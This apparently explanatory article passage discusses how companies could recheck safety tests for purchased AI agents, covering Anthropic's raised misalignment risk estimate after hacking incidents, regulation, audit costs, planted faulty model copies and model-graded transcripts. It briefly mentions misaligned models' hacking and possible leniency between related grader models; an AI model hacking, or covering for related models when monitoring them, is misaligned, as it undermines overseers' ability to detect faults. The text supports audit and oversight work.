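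Sometimes the right response to an incident is to revise the conclusion before revising the test. After the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain. It could do that immediately, whereas writing and checking new scenarios takes longer.

### What the rules require

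Anthropic's compliance framework covers rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. California's act requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but it doesn't set out how to check an individual test. The EU code, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closer to requiring revalidation. Under it, they commit to updating a model's risk report when they have good reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or when something undermines the validity of earlier evaluations.

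Both are aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. They don't cover when a company that has written its own test for a purchased agent should recheck that test. The company would need a contract that provides for things such as notice of major changes in training, continued access to the old agent for comparison, and help with planted faults.

### Cost and who should do the work

Rescoring old reports and reading the agent's code might take a few days. Training 20 faulty copies is much more expensive and usually requires the developer's cooperation. A broad assessment takes even more work. Anthropic says its alignment assessment of Mythos 5 used over a hundred hours of expert time and a very large number of automated tests.

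Whether a check is worth paying for depends on whether its result could change what the company does. Suppose a hidden fault would cost the company $2 million, and reading the logs would cost $60,000 and prevent that loss. If the chance of a fault is 1.8%, the expected loss is $36,000, so reading the logs isn't worth the money. If the chance is 4.5%, the expected loss rises to $90,000 and reading them is worthwhile. A company that stopped reading the logs because of an old 1.8% estimate, when the chance was really 4.5%, would lose an average of $30,000. Spending $5,000 to find out would make sense, but spending $200,000 would not. If the company intends to read the logs whatever the result, it can skip the check.

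The company can best judge whether the tasks resemble its own work, and it can itself do the checks that take little effort. The developer knows how it trained the agent and can make faulty copies of it, but it also benefits from a favorable result. So someone independent of both should choose the faults and keep them secret until the test is over. Outside testers can also catch problems a developer misses. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

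Models can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the September alignment assessment with internal discussions, and it pointed out that the list of the audit's blind spots was incomplete. Favoritism between related models seems to be a minor problem so far. When told that a transcript of bad behavior came from Claude, Mythos 5.1 graded it only about 0.1 points more leniently on a 10-point scale. But that experiment measured only the effect of the label, not whether related models overlook the same faults, so people or unrelated models should review some of the transcripts too.

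Few customers could afford to commission 20 faulty copies. It would be cheaper for the developer to make one set and let an independent tester run many customers' tests on it. The tester would need to replace the faults regularly, or customers would start building their tests around them.
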